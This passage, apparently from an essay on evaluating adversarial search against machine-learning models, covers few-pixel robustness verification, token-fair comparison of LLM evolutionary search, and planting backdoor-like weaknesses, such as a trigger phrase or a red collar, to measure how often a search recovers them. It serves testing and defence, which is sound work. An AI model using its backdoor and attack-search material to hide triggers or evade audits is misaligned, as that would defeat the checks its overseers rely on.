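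Later verifiers needed less computation. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, allowed blocks of different sizes and estimated the computation each plan would take before choosing one. They allowed up to five hours to verify each image. The original check was also needlessly strict, because it let all 30 pixels in a block change even though the attacker could change only five. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) introduced tighter bounds that take this limit into account.

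FocusBranch can also divide the problem by assuming that one particular pixel changes and letting the other four be anywhere in the image. Each check covers about 15.5 billion choices of five pixels, and if all 784 checks succeed, the image is safe. If a check fails, the program assumes that a second particular pixel also changes and repeats the process. It samples a few checks at the start to estimate which approach will be faster.

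Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks with between 384 and 34,688 neurons, using a 48-core processor and four high-end graphics cards. The time limit was 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. Before starting, they set aside every image with a known attack within the pixel limit. These are the totals for the remaining cases, where a case is one image on one network:

| Pixels changed | Choices in a digit image | Cases without a known attack | Proved safe |
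|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 849 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 316 trillion | 646 | 56.8% |

At three pixels, FocusBranch proved 952 of the 954 cases safe. The known attacks had therefore missed at most two vulnerable cases, but search alone could not have established this.

At six pixels, the verifier left 43% of the cases undecided. The largest network was too hard to test beyond three pixels. Deng and colleagues tried only ten images on it. The network classified nine correctly, and they proved eight of those safe, taking an average of 13 minutes each.

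The guarantee also applies only to one image, one network and a fixed number of changed pixels. It doesn't cover a second picture of the same digit, or the same picture tilted slightly, because tilting changes far more than six pixels. For the dog app, proving that changing three pixels can't make it label the dog in one photograph a wolf wouldn't show whether pale ground can.

### Equal budgets and repeated runs

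When proof isn't possible, a search result is only as informative as the comparison used to evaluate it. A fair comparison starts with the search budget, which many studies measure by counting candidates or queries to the target. But a search that uses a language model also uses tokens (words or pieces of words) when the model reads and writes text.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured this token use in searches for better programs, such as schedulers and geometric constructions, rather than attacks. It analysed 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Each evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample, which a language model wrote from the task description alone, used 4,000 to 6,000. Evolved candidates used more because the prompt has to include the program being edited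 and part of the archive. A comparison with equal numbers of candidates therefore gave evolution nearly six times as many tokens as independent sampling.

At equal token budgets, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. The other three, where it won by 23–28%, were all on the Heilbronn problem, a geometric puzzle where repeated edits to a good solution kept improving it. These margins may understate what evolution can do, because its scores were still rising at the largest budget compared, while independent sampling's had nearly levelled off.

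Oved and colleagues emphasise the token count, but judging by their figures, checking the winning programs mattered more. On a task of scheduling 300 transactions, one method seemed to do five times as well as independent sampling. Its best program had scheduled only three, and the scorer had accepted this. With such programs removed, the method's advantage was 3% at equal numbers of candidates and 2% at equal tokens. Across all 15 combinations, comparing at equal tokens instead of equal candidates lowered evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%.

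Attack studies should report both the tokens used and the number of queries to the target, because tokens reflect what the search costs the attacker, while queries determine how much the target's owner could notice or limit. Dong and colleagues also propose a common benchmark that reports search cost and convergence alongside safety and task performance, under the same evaluation budget.

One successful run doesn't establish that a search is reliable. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a certain attack, at least one of ten independent runs will find it 89% of the time. A paper that reports only the best of those runs can make the search look reliable, even though a single run misses the attack 80% of the time. Oved and colleagues ran each combination 40 times, which is enough to see how much the results vary.

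The comparison also needs two kinds of baseline. Random sampling from the same representation shows whether selection and mutation contribute anything. A search that beats random sampling may still be much weaker than existing attacks, so it should also be compared with the strongest known attacks, with their settings tuned on the same budget.

### Planted weaknesses

None of these comparisons shows how many weaknesses a search misses, because nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses. An analyst can, however, plant weaknesses in a model and check whether the search finds them. For the dog app, the analyst could train a copy to answer "wolf" whenever the dog wears a red collar, then have someone who doesn't know about the collar run the search.

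Suppose the analyst plants 20 different weaknesses and the search recovers 14. Its recovery rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46–88%. This rate helps the analyst interpret a clean result on the original app. If the app had a weakness about as hard to find as the planted ones, the search would have had about a 70% chance of finding it.

The reasons for the six misses help determine whether more searching would find them. If the search recovers a weakness in three runs out of ten, a larger budget should help. If it never recovers the red collar because the graphics program can't draw collars, more runs will miss it too, and the analyst has to change the representation. It would be a mistake to treat ten clean runs as ten independent chances of detection, since they may all miss a weakness for the same reason.

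The planted weaknesses need to vary in kind as well as in difficulty. Pale ground can raise the app's confidence in "wolf" gradually, so the search can build on small increases. It can't do this when a weakness appears only if a prompt contains one exact phrase, because every near miss scores the same as an ordinary prompt. Even if a search recovers many gradual weaknesses, we can't infer much about its chance of finding a hidden phrase.

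Evolutionary search can find planted triggers in some settings. Dong and colleagues describe a defence that uses it to find the small region of an image that sets off a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. The defence starts from inputs that already look suspicious, but an analyst testing a new model has no such clue. Natural weaknesses may also be easier or harder to find than planted ones, so the recovery rate is an estimate for the kinds of weakness the analyst thought to plant.
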